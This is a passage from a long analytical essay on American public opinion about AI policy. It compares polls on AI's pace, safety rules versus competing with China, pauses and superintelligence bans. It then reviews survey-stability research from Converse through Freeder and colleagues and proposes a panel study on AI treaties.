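### Goals that people rate one at a time

Part of the contradiction comes from where analysts divide the response scale. Pew's 43% includes only people who called American leadership extremely or very important. Adding those who said "somewhat important" brings it to 77%. RAND's 72% includes everyone who answered above the midpoint, and counting only scores of eight or more would give 56%. The two surveys may have found similar support for American leadership, even though RAND reported a large majority and Pew a minority.

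Two positions can also both be popular when largely different people hold them. Suppose that 48% of AP-NORC's sample gave competition with China a high rating. Since 64% said AI was developing too fast, at least 12% of adults must have held both views (64 + 48 − 100), but the overlap need not be any larger. The party figures suggest that the two groups differ. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, while Republicans were more likely to prioritize competing with China. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important.

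Many people did rate two apparently competing goals highly, which the question allowed. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI, so on the same assumption at least 28% of adults gave high ratings to both that and competing with China. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), most people also gave high ratings to protecting workers, limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Competing with China scored lowest of the six goals in that account, and this ranking is better evidence of people's priorities than any single rating.

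Sometimes the two views contradict each other only in wording. Public Citizen (2026) cites an Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advancement, so at least 42% agreed with both. People who find the pace of AI hard to cope with have an obvious reason to think that people must work to keep up with it.

Wanting to win the race and wanting AI to slow down can also be consistent as policy, because America could slow down and stay ahead if China slowed down too. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most voters surveyed by Change Research in March 2025 supported both maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development. In the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), two-thirds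 of likely voters ranked keeping powerful AI from America's adversaries above faster innovation, while 21% preferred innovation. Limits on chip exports would let a government compete with China without speeding up development at home.

Winning the race and slowing down are harder to combine for the 36% of Americans who think China is already ahead. If they are right, America would stay behind if both countries slowed down at the same rate, and would fall further behind if it slowed down alone.

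"Leadership" may also mean something other than beating China. RAND found that people more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership, after allowing for sex, education and age. Yet they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND interprets this as a sign that many Americans value leadership because they want the technology's benefits. If familiarity simply made people give higher ratings to anything connected with AI, it should also have raised their concern about China.

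### What slowing down would cost

The result of a trade-off question depends on what the pollster says each choice would cost.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which most voters preferred careful development to a rapid effort to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that a similar majority favoured protecting the public over promoting innovation. The poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) contrasted getting AI right the first time with developing it quickly. Politico's *Poll* (2026) describes the outlet's own survey, which presented faster development in China as the downside of safety.

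| Poll | Sample and pollster | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults; university | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | 86% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters; news organisation | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
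| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters; news organisation | Protect the public, or promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Axios, 2025 | Americans; news organisation | Develop AI slowly even if that delays breakthroughs, or quickly even with mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters; advocacy and research group | Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% to 19% |
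| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters; polling firm | Stricter rules even if America may lose its lead to China, or not | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, May 2026 | Trump voters outside the MAGA movement; news organisation | Safe, well-regulated AI even if China develops faster, or speed to beat China even with fewer safeguards | 54% for safety |
| Politico, in the same poll | MAGA Trump voters | As above | 42% to 42% |

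When the stated downside was slower development or less innovation, between 69% and 86% chose safety. Support was apparently weaker when the downside was a Chinese advantage. In the Napolitan poll, which asked about the risk that strict rules might let China take the lead, people saw limited regulation as the bigger risk by only 43% to 33%.

The Fox question of December 2025 mentioned China but left much of the downside of caution unstated. Respondents were told that rapid development was meant to keep America ahead and that the careful option would manage risks, but not that caution might let China overtake the United States. Some will have made the connection, but others could have chosen caution without thinking they were giving anything up.

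Politico's results look low partly because they cover only Trump voters. A fairer comparison is with Republicans in the Fox poll of the same month, 77% of whom put protecting the public before innovation. Most Trump voters are Republicans, so the mention of China probably explains much of the difference between that 77% and Politico's 54% and 42%. The fast option in the Politico question also came with "fewer safeguards", which should have made safety more attractive.

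The Change Research poll is the main evidence that people still support safety when China is mentioned. Swartz reports that a majority of the whole sample favoured stricter rules, and that more Republicans favoured them than opposed them. He concludes that voters want both safety and a lead, but mostly choose safety when they can't have both. However, respondents only had to accept *potentially* losing the lead, and some may have thought that would never happen.

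The Fox polls are also good evidence that voters respond to the substance of a trade-off. In December, when the alternative to caution was staying ahead of China, people aged 65 and over were less cautious than people under 30. In May, when the alternative was innovation, the older group was much more cautious, and 88% of them put the public first, compared with 66% of the younger group. This reversal would be odd if people simply picked whatever sounded safest, but it makes sense if older voters care more about American leadership. In Pew Research Center's survey, 56% of the oldest group called that leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of the youngest.

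### Slowing, pausing and banning

The public seems much keener on slowing AI down than on stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summed up a September poll as finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Dean Ball, the lead author of the White House's AI plan, also concluded from the Politico survey that people don't want to shut AI down.

Other polls seem to show support for slowing down. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) describes a survey by the progressive firm Data for Progress on a bill that would ban some AI systems and pause work on others. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restraint, found wide support for an immediate pause. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by the communications firm Bryson Gillette in which most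 voters opposed building superintelligent AI.

| Poll | Sample and pollster | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September 2026 | Americans; news organisation | Slowing or stopping AI development | Americans wanted to slow it, not stop it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults; university | Four options for what American AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
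| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters; progressive polling firm | The Sanders-Casar bill | 68% support |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults; advocacy group | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds support |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters; communications firm | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
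| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters; advocacy and research group | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |

The number of options accounts for much of the spread. Quinnipiac let people choose between stopping and slowing down, so its 30% includes only those who preferred to stop. If three-quarters of the 47% who chose "slow down" would accept a pause when offered nothing milder, support for a pause would be about 65% (30 + 0.75 × 47), close to the Future of Life Institute's result. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two surveys were almost a year apart.

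The 68% support for the Sanders-Casar bill covers several policies. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new regulator set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Someone who liked only the regulator might support the whole bill, while someone else might want the ban but object to the pause. A single answer can't show either view.

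Respondents must also have relied heavily on the pollster's description of the bill, because few voters could have studied it so soon. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, announced it on 3 September, and Common Dreams published the poll result a week later.

Even the word "superintelligence" was defined in different ways. Bryson Gillette defined it for respondents as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that developers could easily modify to do so. A voter might oppose AI that is smarter than humans but be happy to use AI that only matches them.

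Giving only one side's arguments in a poll question can increase support for that side. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, the share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, still a minority, after people had considered the threat of China leading in AI. The University of Maryland (2025) found that people were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, yet majorities still favoured all five proposals for regulating AI at home. A one-sided question can therefore exaggerate a majority that would exist anyway, but pollsters can measure the exaggeration for a particular bill only if they also present the opposing case.

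### What do people picture when they hear "AI"?

People may also answer differently because they have different technologies in mind. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven tried to explain why two 2025 polls seemed to disagree. Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans split almost evenly, 42% to 41%. Pew asked how people felt about AI, and 50% were concerned while 10% were excited.

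In October 2025, Second Raven, a newsletter about public opinion, asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT. Others thought of virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some imagined a futuristic AI unlike anything they used.

Whether people had considered AI's effects on society or only its usefulness to themselves mattered more. Only 36% had considered any effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance. Among people who thought only of themselves, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed, compared with 31% and 39% among those who considered society.

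If these thoughts shaped the answers, public opinion could shift because people started to think about AI differently, even if they learned nothing new about it. For example, if the share who considered society rose from 36% to 60% and each group answered as before, agreement that AI's benefits are greater would drop from 51% to 43%.

The study is too weak to prove that this is what happens. Like some of Zaller and Feldman's respondents, people explained their thoughts only after answering, so they may have been justifying an answer they had already given. Second Raven's statement that what people had in mind "entirely" determined the results is therefore too strong. Only about 180 people were in the group who considered society. When Second Raven repeated the Ipsos question, 20% disagreed, compared with 41% in the original poll. Second Raven did not repeat Pew's question, so it could not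 show that the same contrast explains Pew's result.

The study also left out competition with China. A question about national leadership may make people think of weapons and industry, while a question about pace may make them think of jobs and chatbots. Someone could then want America to lead in one kind of AI and slow down another. The Minnesota truck driver quoted by Fortune worried about a line of self-driving trucks on a local motorway, and then brought up the robots in the film *Terminator*. He evidently counted both as AI, and a pollster would have recorded a single answer.

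### Does it matter who pays for the poll?

Groups on opposite sides of the debate have published polls with large majorities that favour their side. TechNet (2025), which represents technology executives, reported that almost 70% of voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI and might threaten American security. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Both questions seem to have presented a danger with no opposing argument. Many voters probably have both worries, so both results can be accurate even though campaigners use them to support different policies.

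A dispute over state AI laws shows how two sponsors can get seemingly incompatible results from similar opinions. TechNet reported that 75% of voters wanted a single national AI policy and 68% agreed that state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. The AI Policy Institute reported that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, but another 50% chose a middle option, letting states regulate until Congress passes a law. Together, these groups make up the 66% who would let national rules replace state ones at some point, almost the same as TechNet's 68%.

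On the choice between safety and innovation, the advocates' figures look no more extreme than the journalists'. Fox News found 80% to 19% for protecting the public, and the AI Policy Institute found 69% to 19% for safety review. Among people who chose a side, support for safety was 81% in the Fox poll and 78% in the institute's. The 11-point gap in overall support for safety therefore comes mostly from the larger share of undecided voters in the institute's poll.

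*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes artists whose work AI threatens. The sponsor had an obvious interest in the result, but AP-NORC, which did not, also found that people considered human control of AI more important than competing with China. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's survey found support for a pause within the range of 57% to 69% that YouGov found for a six-month pause in 2023.

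These comparisons suggest that sponsors influence results mainly by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. The comparisons include too few close matches to rule out other effects, and a group can leave an unwelcome result unpublished. The AI Policy Institute published its complete questions and results, which makes its survey easier to trust than a press release with a few percentages. Research organisations also choose what to emphasise, as RAND did with its "resounding yes".

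### Which results recur

The most consistent finding is that people think AI is moving too fast. Between 57% and 71% said so in four polls by different organisations, with and without a "not sure" option, and no more than 8% said it was too slow. The size of the gap between the parties is less certain. It was 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll but five in YouGov's survey at the end of May (71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly). President Trump has opposed a slowdown because of China, so some Republicans may have followed him, but the pollsters' methods may also explain the change.

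Support for safety rules over faster development is almost as consistent, appearing in polls by a university, news organisations and advocacy groups. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards instead of no regulation. Most Americans also consider leadership in AI at least somewhat important, but far fewer consider it urgent.

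Large majorities for a pause or a ban are less dependable, because they tend to appear when the poll offers no milder form of restraint. Large majorities prefer caution to beating China only when the question leaves out the possibility that China will win. When pollsters mention that possibility, the results range from a tie to a majority for safety. Too few of these polls have surveyed the same groups of voters to establish which result is typical.

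Support for international restraint also depends on the alternative offered. In the Maryland poll, 77% favoured a treaty when the only other answer was "Oppose". When Fox News asked in May 2026 whether America should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, 51% chose coordination and 49% independence. About six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. A voter could consistently favour the treaty in the first poll and independence in the second if she thinks a treaty is better than nothing but would rather America wrote its own rules.

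## Do the same people give the same answers later?

Overall support for an AI treaty can stay the same from one poll to the next even if many people switch sides. To find out whether individuals keep their opinions, researchers have to interview the same people again. They have done this on many political issues since the 1950s, but on very few questions about AI.

### Three interviews in four years

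The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed the same American adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960. For his 1964 essay, Philip Converse compared each person's answers from one interview to the next.

Most of the questions were statements about domestic policy, such as that the government should make sure everyone who wanted a job could find one, or that it "should leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". Three dealt with foreign policy: that America should give economic help to poorer countries even if they couldn't pay for it, that it should keep soldiers overseas to help countries opposed to communism, and that it "would be better off if we just stayed home".

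On a typical statement, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in both interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about 10 in 20 would have done so.

Converse also calculated correlations between people's answers in different interviews. A correlation of 1 means people kept the same order, from most in favour to most against, and 0 means their earlier answers did not help predict their later ones. According to Smith, the correlations over two years were between 0.3 and 0.5. Loyalty to a political party was far more stable than any opinion on policy. Converse found this ironic, because in theory people support a party to get the policies they want.

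The most stable policy opinions were about school desegregation and fair treatment for black Americans, followed closely by opinions on job guarantees. Opinions on foreign economic and military aid were among the least stable. Answers to the statement about staying home were more stable than opinions on either kind of aid, so people's general view of America's role in the world was steadier than their views on particular foreign policies. An AI treaty is more like foreign aid than like staying home, because it is also a particular way of dealing with other countries.

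Politicians seemed much more consistent. Converse had not interviewed them repeatedly, but he estimated from votes in Congress that 18 out of 20 congressmen would take the same side two years later. The comparison is weak because congressmen vote in public and have to explain any change of position to voters and party leaders, while survey respondents can contradict an old answer without anyone noticing.

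### The black-and-white model

Converse had two reasons to doubt that real changes of mind explained the low correlations. First, the overall share of people giving each answer hardly changed, so almost equal numbers of people would have had to switch in each direction, on one issue after another. Second, the correlations over four years were about as high as those over two. If people had gradually been changing their minds, their 1960 answers should have resembled their 1958 answers more than their 1956 answers.

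Converse proposed a "black and white" model in which, on any issue, some people hold an opinion that never changes and everyone else answers at random in every interview. If this is right, only about 30% of people held an opinion on a typical issue. That 30% would always repeat their answer and the other 70% would repeat it half the time, which gives the observed repeat rate of 13 in 20 (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65).

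Suppose 60% of people hold fixed opinions on a proposal, with 70% of them in favour, and the other 40% answer by tossing a coin. Support is 62% in every round of interviews (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5), even though half of the coin-tossers, or 20% of the whole sample, switch sides between any two rounds.

The correlation between answers in the two interviews is about 0.58. The 42% with a favourable opinion and a quarter of the coin-tossers answer in favour both times, for a total of 52%. If the two answers were unrelated, the total would be 38.4% (0.62 × 0.62). The correlation is the difference between these two figures, 0.136, divided by the variance of a single answer, 0.236 (0.62 × 0.38).

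A third interview can test the model. The model assumes that nobody with an opinion switches, so the 20% who changed sides between the first two interviews must all be coin-tossers, and their second answers should not predict their third. If they had been persuaded instead, most of them would have kept their new opinion.

The remaining 80% are the 60% with opinions and the 20% who tossed a coin and got the same answer twice. Across the whole 80%, the second and third answers should have a correlation of about 0.73.

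Converse first tried this test on the statement about electric power and housing, which had the least stable answers. Little had happened in those years that might have changed anyone's mind about it. The model predicted a correlation of zero between the second and third answers of people who had switched, and 0.47 for the rest. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49.

The other issues fitted less well, with correlations closer to 0.07 and 0.35. Converse thought a small group of people had changed their minds on those issues, but that most of the switching was still random.

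### Were the questions too vague?

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same interviews and attributed the inconsistency to the questions. Someone who wanted public power stations but private housing, for example, had no good answer to a statement that combined the two. She might have agreed in 1956 while thinking about housing and disagreed in 1958 while thinking about electricity, without changing either opinion. Achen estimated the amount of this kind of measurement error in the answers and concluded that it explained nearly all of the inconsistency.

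Achen also found that informed and uninformed people differed only slightly in how consistent their answers were. If ignorance made people answer at random, informed people should have been much more consistent. Converse had rewritten the questions for candidates for Congress because he thought sophisticated people would struggle to answer the simple versions meant for the general public without long qualifications. Achen took this as a sign that the original questions were weak.

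Converse's test does not rule out Achen's explanation. Suppose that everybody has a fixed opinion on a proposal, with about 65% in favour, but a vague question makes 11% of answers come out wrong each time. The results look almost the same as if 40% of people were tossing coins:

| | 40% toss a coin | Everyone has an opinion, but 11% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support in each interview | 62% | 62% |
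| People who switch sides between two interviews | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation between two interviews | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Correlation between second and third answers, people who switched | 0 | 0 |
| The same correlation, everyone else | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Support in the third interview among people who switched | 50% | 62% |

Only the last row differs. Coin-tossers split evenly, whereas people with opinions tend to give the same answers again. If the public is equally divided on an issue, even that difference disappears.

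Converse had a better argument from a different set of results. People who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave answers on it that were almost as stable as party loyalty. If vague questions made answers unstable, these people's answers should have been unstable too. But the groups were small, and people who care about an issue may also find it easier to guess what a vague question means.

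Smith thinks the dispute relied on too sharp a distinction between people with firm opinions and people who answer at random. Many people fall in between, with weak or confused thoughts on an issue, and neither model accounts for them.

### Separating error from change

By interviewing the same people three times, researchers can estimate reliability, the share of the variation in answers that comes from people's opinions rather than measurement error. The sociologist David Heise published a method for this in 1969. It assumes that reliability is the same in every interview, that errors in one interview are unrelated to errors in the next, and that someone's opinion in the third interview depends on her opinion in the first only through her opinion in the second.

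Call the correlation between answers in the first and second interviews r12, between the second and third r23, and between the first and third r13. Each is lower than the correlation between the underlying opinions, because error weakens it. If ρ is reliability, and s12 and s23 are the correlations between the opinions themselves, then:

- r12 = ρ × s12
- r23 = ρ × s23
- r13 = ρ × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels out everything except ρ, so reliability is r12 × r23 / r13.

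Suppose the answers correlate at 0.50 between neighbouring interviews and 0.45 between the first and last. Reliability is then 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.45, or about 0.56. Dividing 0.50 by 0.56 gives a correlation of 0.90 between people's opinions in neighbouring interviews. The answers would seem unstable because a poor question was measuring fairly stable opinions.

This method makes Converse's respondents look very consistent. If all three correlations are 0.4, reliability is 0.4 and the opinions correlate perfectly. But the coin-toss example also gives three equal correlations, of 0.58, so the method implies perfectly stable opinions there too, although 40% of the people in it have none. The formula can separate real change from random variation, but it treats all random variation as error and can't distinguish what comes from the question from what comes from the person.

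### Averaging several questions

Political scientists later tried to reduce measurement error by averaging each person's answers to several questions on the same subject, so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder reported in 2008 that these averages were much more stable than single answers. From this they argued that most citizens hold stable opinions, at least on broad subjects such as economic policy.

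*The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, by Freeder, Lenz and Turney, compares Americans' answers in 1972 and 1976 to four economic questions, which covered taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. The average correlation between the two years' answers was 0.43 for a single question and 0.61 for all four combined.

Freeder and his co-authors object that averaging reduces random variation from any source, including people who have no opinion. In the coin-toss example, suppose the same 60% give their fixed answer to four similar questions and the same 40% toss a coin for each. Averaging the four answers raises the correlation between interviews from 0.58 to 0.84, even though nobody has gained an opinion. This happens because the coin-tossers' averages cluster near the middle, so their random variation lowers the correlation less.

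A fairer test compares people we would expect to have opinions with people we would not. Earlier researchers usually divided people by general political knowledge and found only modest differences in how stable their answers were. In the 1972–76 interviews, the correlation between earlier and later answers was 0.57 for the least knowledgeable fifth of people and 0.67 for the most knowledgeable fifth.

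Freeder and colleagues instead looked at whether people knew which positions go together, by asking them to place the presidential candidates on the same issues. People counted as fully informed if they knew which candidate was further to the left on all four issues in both years. Their averaged answers had a correlation of 0.88 between the two years, compared with only 0.36 for people who got none of the issues right. The pattern recurred in later American and British surveys, and Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

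Bad questions alone can't easily explain these results, since both groups answered the same ones. Part of the gap could arise because people who know where the candidates stand also tend to hold more extreme views, which raises the correlation. However, other measures of stability gave similar results.

The direction of causation is less clear. Some people may learn the candidates' positions because they already care about an issue. Others may learn the positions first and then adopt their party's view, which would fit the finding that informed people had stable opinions mainly when they agreed with their party. An opinion adopted from a party is still real, but it could change quickly if the party changed its position.

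This suggests that many opinions on AI policy will be unstable until voters learn where the parties stand. In September 2026, a third of Democrats could not say whether President Trump put AI safety or innovation first. Democrats are probably no more likely to know the parties' positions on an AI treaty.

### Americans interviewed twice about AI

Interviews with the same people about AI are rare. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, and interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July. It published four correlations:

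| Question | Correlation over about four months |
|---|---|
| How often the person had used AI in the past month | 0.66 |
| Expected impact of AI on the United States over ten years | 0.64 |
| How much the person had heard about AI | 0.56 |
| Support for or opposition to new data centres in the area | 0.55 |

These figures are higher than most of Converse's, but his interviews were two years apart and he used a type of correlation that usually gives lower numbers. Freeder and colleagues regard correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.6 as only slightly better. By that standard, Americans' views on AI are far from random but not very settled.

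Answers to the question about AI's impact were almost as consistent as people's reports of their own recent behaviour, which is a good result. But the correlation covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people. Most of the others had presumably said "not sure" at least once, and they are the people most likely to lack an opinion.

Individuals' views of AI changed a good deal even though the overall result did not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that Americans' broader views of AI had remained stable, with 39% expecting a negative impact on the country, about the same as in the spring. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, a correlation of 0.64 between people's earlier and later answers would mean that 18% had changed sides ((1 − 0.64) ÷ 2 = 0.18).

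Opposition to data centres rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, which used the same question, so wording can't explain the rise. Among people interviewed both times, the increase was 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Opposition grew by 12 points among Democrats, 15 among Republicans and 16 among people aged 65 and over. People answering at random could not have produced this change, because about as many of them would have moved towards support as away from it.

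The low correlation of 0.55 is therefore partly a sign of real change. If everyone had moved the same distance towards opposition, the correlation would have stayed high, so some people must have moved further than others or in the opposite direction. As Zaller and Feldman point out, two interviews are not enough to separate real change from random fluctuation. A third interview might show whether the new opponents of data centres had made up their minds or were only reacting to the many complaints they had heard that spring.

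None of the four correlations concerns a national policy. Annenberg asked twice whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the spring 65% said it had, and in the summer 68% did, but Annenberg did not publish a correlation. It asked about AI's impact on competition with China only in the spring, when 30% were not sure. There seem to be no published correlations of this kind for AI treaties, a pause in development or rivalry with China, so any estimate of how stable these opinions are is a guess based on other issues.

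Other studies have followed the same people but asked them about different things. *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, from the German research institute IWM, describes the AI Trends panel, which measures people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them. IWM collected its six waves between September 2024 and July 2025, usually about two months apart, and has made the data public. Researchers could use the data to estimate how reliably people answer these questions about AI, but not how reliably they answer questions about what governments should do about it.

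Even experts are hard to survey repeatedly over several years. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers contacted 352 machine-learning specialists about three years after they had made predictions in 2016. Only 84 replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. With so few people, a correlation of 0.50 between earlier and later answers could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from 0.25 to 0.69.

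### What new samples can show

Most evidence on how opinion about AI has changed comes from asking new people the same question. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 1,500 adults in Switzerland in early 2022 and a similar number in the summer of 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI rose sharply. The share of respondents who found it "not acceptable at all" to use AI in decisions rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%.

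If the Swiss surveys' samples were representative, at least 7% of Swiss adults must have moved to complete rejection. But the share who changed their answers in either direction could be several times larger. The surveys also can't show that ChatGPT caused the shift, because other events in those 17 months could have affected opinion too.

More frequent surveys can at least help show when opinion changed. For *Support for AI Development* (2024), the sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones set up a system that has asked 11 new Americans every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. By May 2026 it had reached 8,551 people. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. Support seems to have risen until about April 2025 and then fallen, though Jones calls this part of the analysis speculative, and the respondents were people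 who take online surveys for money.

Jones also found that Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats from December 2024, just after their party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Perhaps people like powerful technologies more when their own party is in charge. But the respondents were different each day, so another possibility is that some supporters of AI had started to call themselves Republicans. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show whether their party or their view of AI had changed.

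The longest American trends have the same limitation. Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up from 37% in 2021. Among Democrats, the figure rose from 31% to 51%. Random answers are unlikely to produce a change that large and steady, but the change is in general feeling about AI, not in views on a policy.

Even the overall results on rivalry with China are hard to compare over time. Swartz describes two Change Research surveys as a consistent pattern because most voters in both preferred stricter AI rules. In the March 2025 survey, the drawback of stricter rules was that American companies might become less competitive globally, while in April 2026 it was that America might lose its lead to China. The surveys used different samples and wording, so similar results don't show that anyone's opinion stayed the same.

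Researchers sometimes describe studies like these in terms that suggest they followed the same people over time. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) calls its American surveys of 2021 and 2023 "longitudinal", but anyone who had taken part in one survey was excluded from the next. This made the samples easier to compare, but it meant the surveys could not measure individual change. Another survey asked local policymakers in the United States about AI in 2022 and 2023. Comparing the averages from the two waves can show whether officials as a group became more worried after ChatGPT, but finding out whether a particular official changed her mind requires linking her answers from both years.

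New samples can't detect non-attitudes, but they have some advantages. They don't lose people who get bored and drop out, and nobody's answers are affected by having taken part before. They could also supply much of the regular tracking that Dreksler and colleagues found lacking.

### A study that would settle the matter

A panel study with three interviews could show how many Americans answer questions about AI treaties at random. The interviews might be three months apart, which is long enough for most people to forget their earlier answers. The questions would have to be identical each time. They would also have to state what the treaty would forbid, which countries would join and how inspectors would check compliance, so that vague wording would be unlikely to explain inconsistent answers.

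The treaty question is well suited to the test that divided Converse and Achen, because opinion on it is lopsided. Suppose support is 77% in every interview, as in the Maryland poll. If the people who switch between the first two interviews are choosing between the two answers at random, about 50% of them should favour the treaty in the third. If they have fixed opinions that the question sometimes fails to record, about 77% should. If they have changed their minds, most should stick with their second answer, and the correlation between the first and third interviews should be lower than the correlations between consecutive interviews.

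About 1,500 people would be enough to start such a study. If it kept 93% from one interview to the next, as Annenberg did, about 1,300 would complete all three. If 20% of them switched sides, researchers could test the predictions on about 260 people. The margin of error would be about six points, far smaller than the gap between 50% and 77%. The small group of people who follow both AI and foreign affairs would need a larger sample of its own.

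The questionnaire should include several questions on each subject, some worded so that people who favour restraint have to disagree. Otherwise, people who agree with everything would appear to have stable opinions. The questionnaire should also include questions on party loyalty, as a benchmark, and on whether people know where Trump and the leaders of both parties stand on AI. If only people who knew the leaders' positions gave stable answers, that would support Freeder and colleagues.

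Repeated interviews might lead people to form opinions they would not otherwise have had. The researchers could check for this by asking a new sample the same questions at the time of the third interview. If the new respondents answered "not sure" much more often, the earlier interviews had probably changed the original participants.

Stable answers could still be non-attitudes if they came only from a general dislike of new technology. To check for this, the study could also measure general attitudes to AI. LMU Munich's *Measuring attitudes towards AI* describes a six-item scale for doing so, tested in Germany and the United States. If people's answers about the treaty in the first interview helped to predict their answers in the third, even among people with the same general attitude, at least some respondents would have a view on the treaty itself.

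A bolder check would be to ask about a made-up AI agreement with a plausible name in all three interviews. If people's answers about it were as stable as their answers about a treaty, stability would be poor evidence that they had an opinion on either.

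## Do broader beliefs and exposure to arguments show real opinions behind the answers?

People who have never thought about AI treaties may have held firm views for years about war, foreign governments and new technology. They can use those views to answer a question about a treaty in seconds, and they might give the same answer a year later. Strictly speaking, the answer is a non-attitude, because they had no opinion on the treaty before the interview, but a government could still learn something true from it about what they want. This is the main argument against dismissing such answers. Researchers can test it by checking whether people's answers fit their broader beliefs and whether people keep those answers after hearing a good argument for the other side.

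### From general beliefs to particular policies

Political scientists used to look for order in people's opinions by checking whether views on one policy predicted views on another, or whether they matched a liberal or conservative outlook. On foreign policy they found little. In 1987 Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley proposed that the order ran from general beliefs down to particular ones. Their hierarchical model has three levels:

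- Core values are the most general, such as patriotism or a belief that killing in war is wrong.
- Postures are broad beliefs about how a government should act abroad, such as militarism (relying on armed strength) or isolationism.
- Policy preferences concern particular decisions, such as whether to build a new missile.

Each level shapes the one below it. Someone who thinks that killing in war is wrong will tend to distrust military strength, and so will probably oppose a new missile even if she has only just heard of it. Her views on two policies need not match, because they may come from different postures. A weak correlation between two policy answers is therefore poor evidence that people had no basis for either.

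In *Foreign-Policy Belief Systems in Comparative Perspective*, which compares the United States and Costa Rica, Hurwitz (1993) summarises earlier American research as showing consistent and structured attitudes. Peffley and Hurwitz also tested questions about postures in the 1987 election-study interviews, in which Zaller and Feldman found so much ambivalence. In *Report on Foreign Policy Items, 1987 Pilot Study*, they argue that such questions are better than traditional ones partly because they don't depend on current events. For example, proposals for AI treaties change every year, but pollsters could ask for decades whether America should rely on agreements with its rivals.

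Later research found that people who knew a lot about politics and people who knew little had much the same system of values and foreign-policy beliefs. On economic policy, however, Freeder and colleagues found stable views mainly among people who knew where the candidates stood. On foreign policy, values may partly make up for not knowing the parties' positions.

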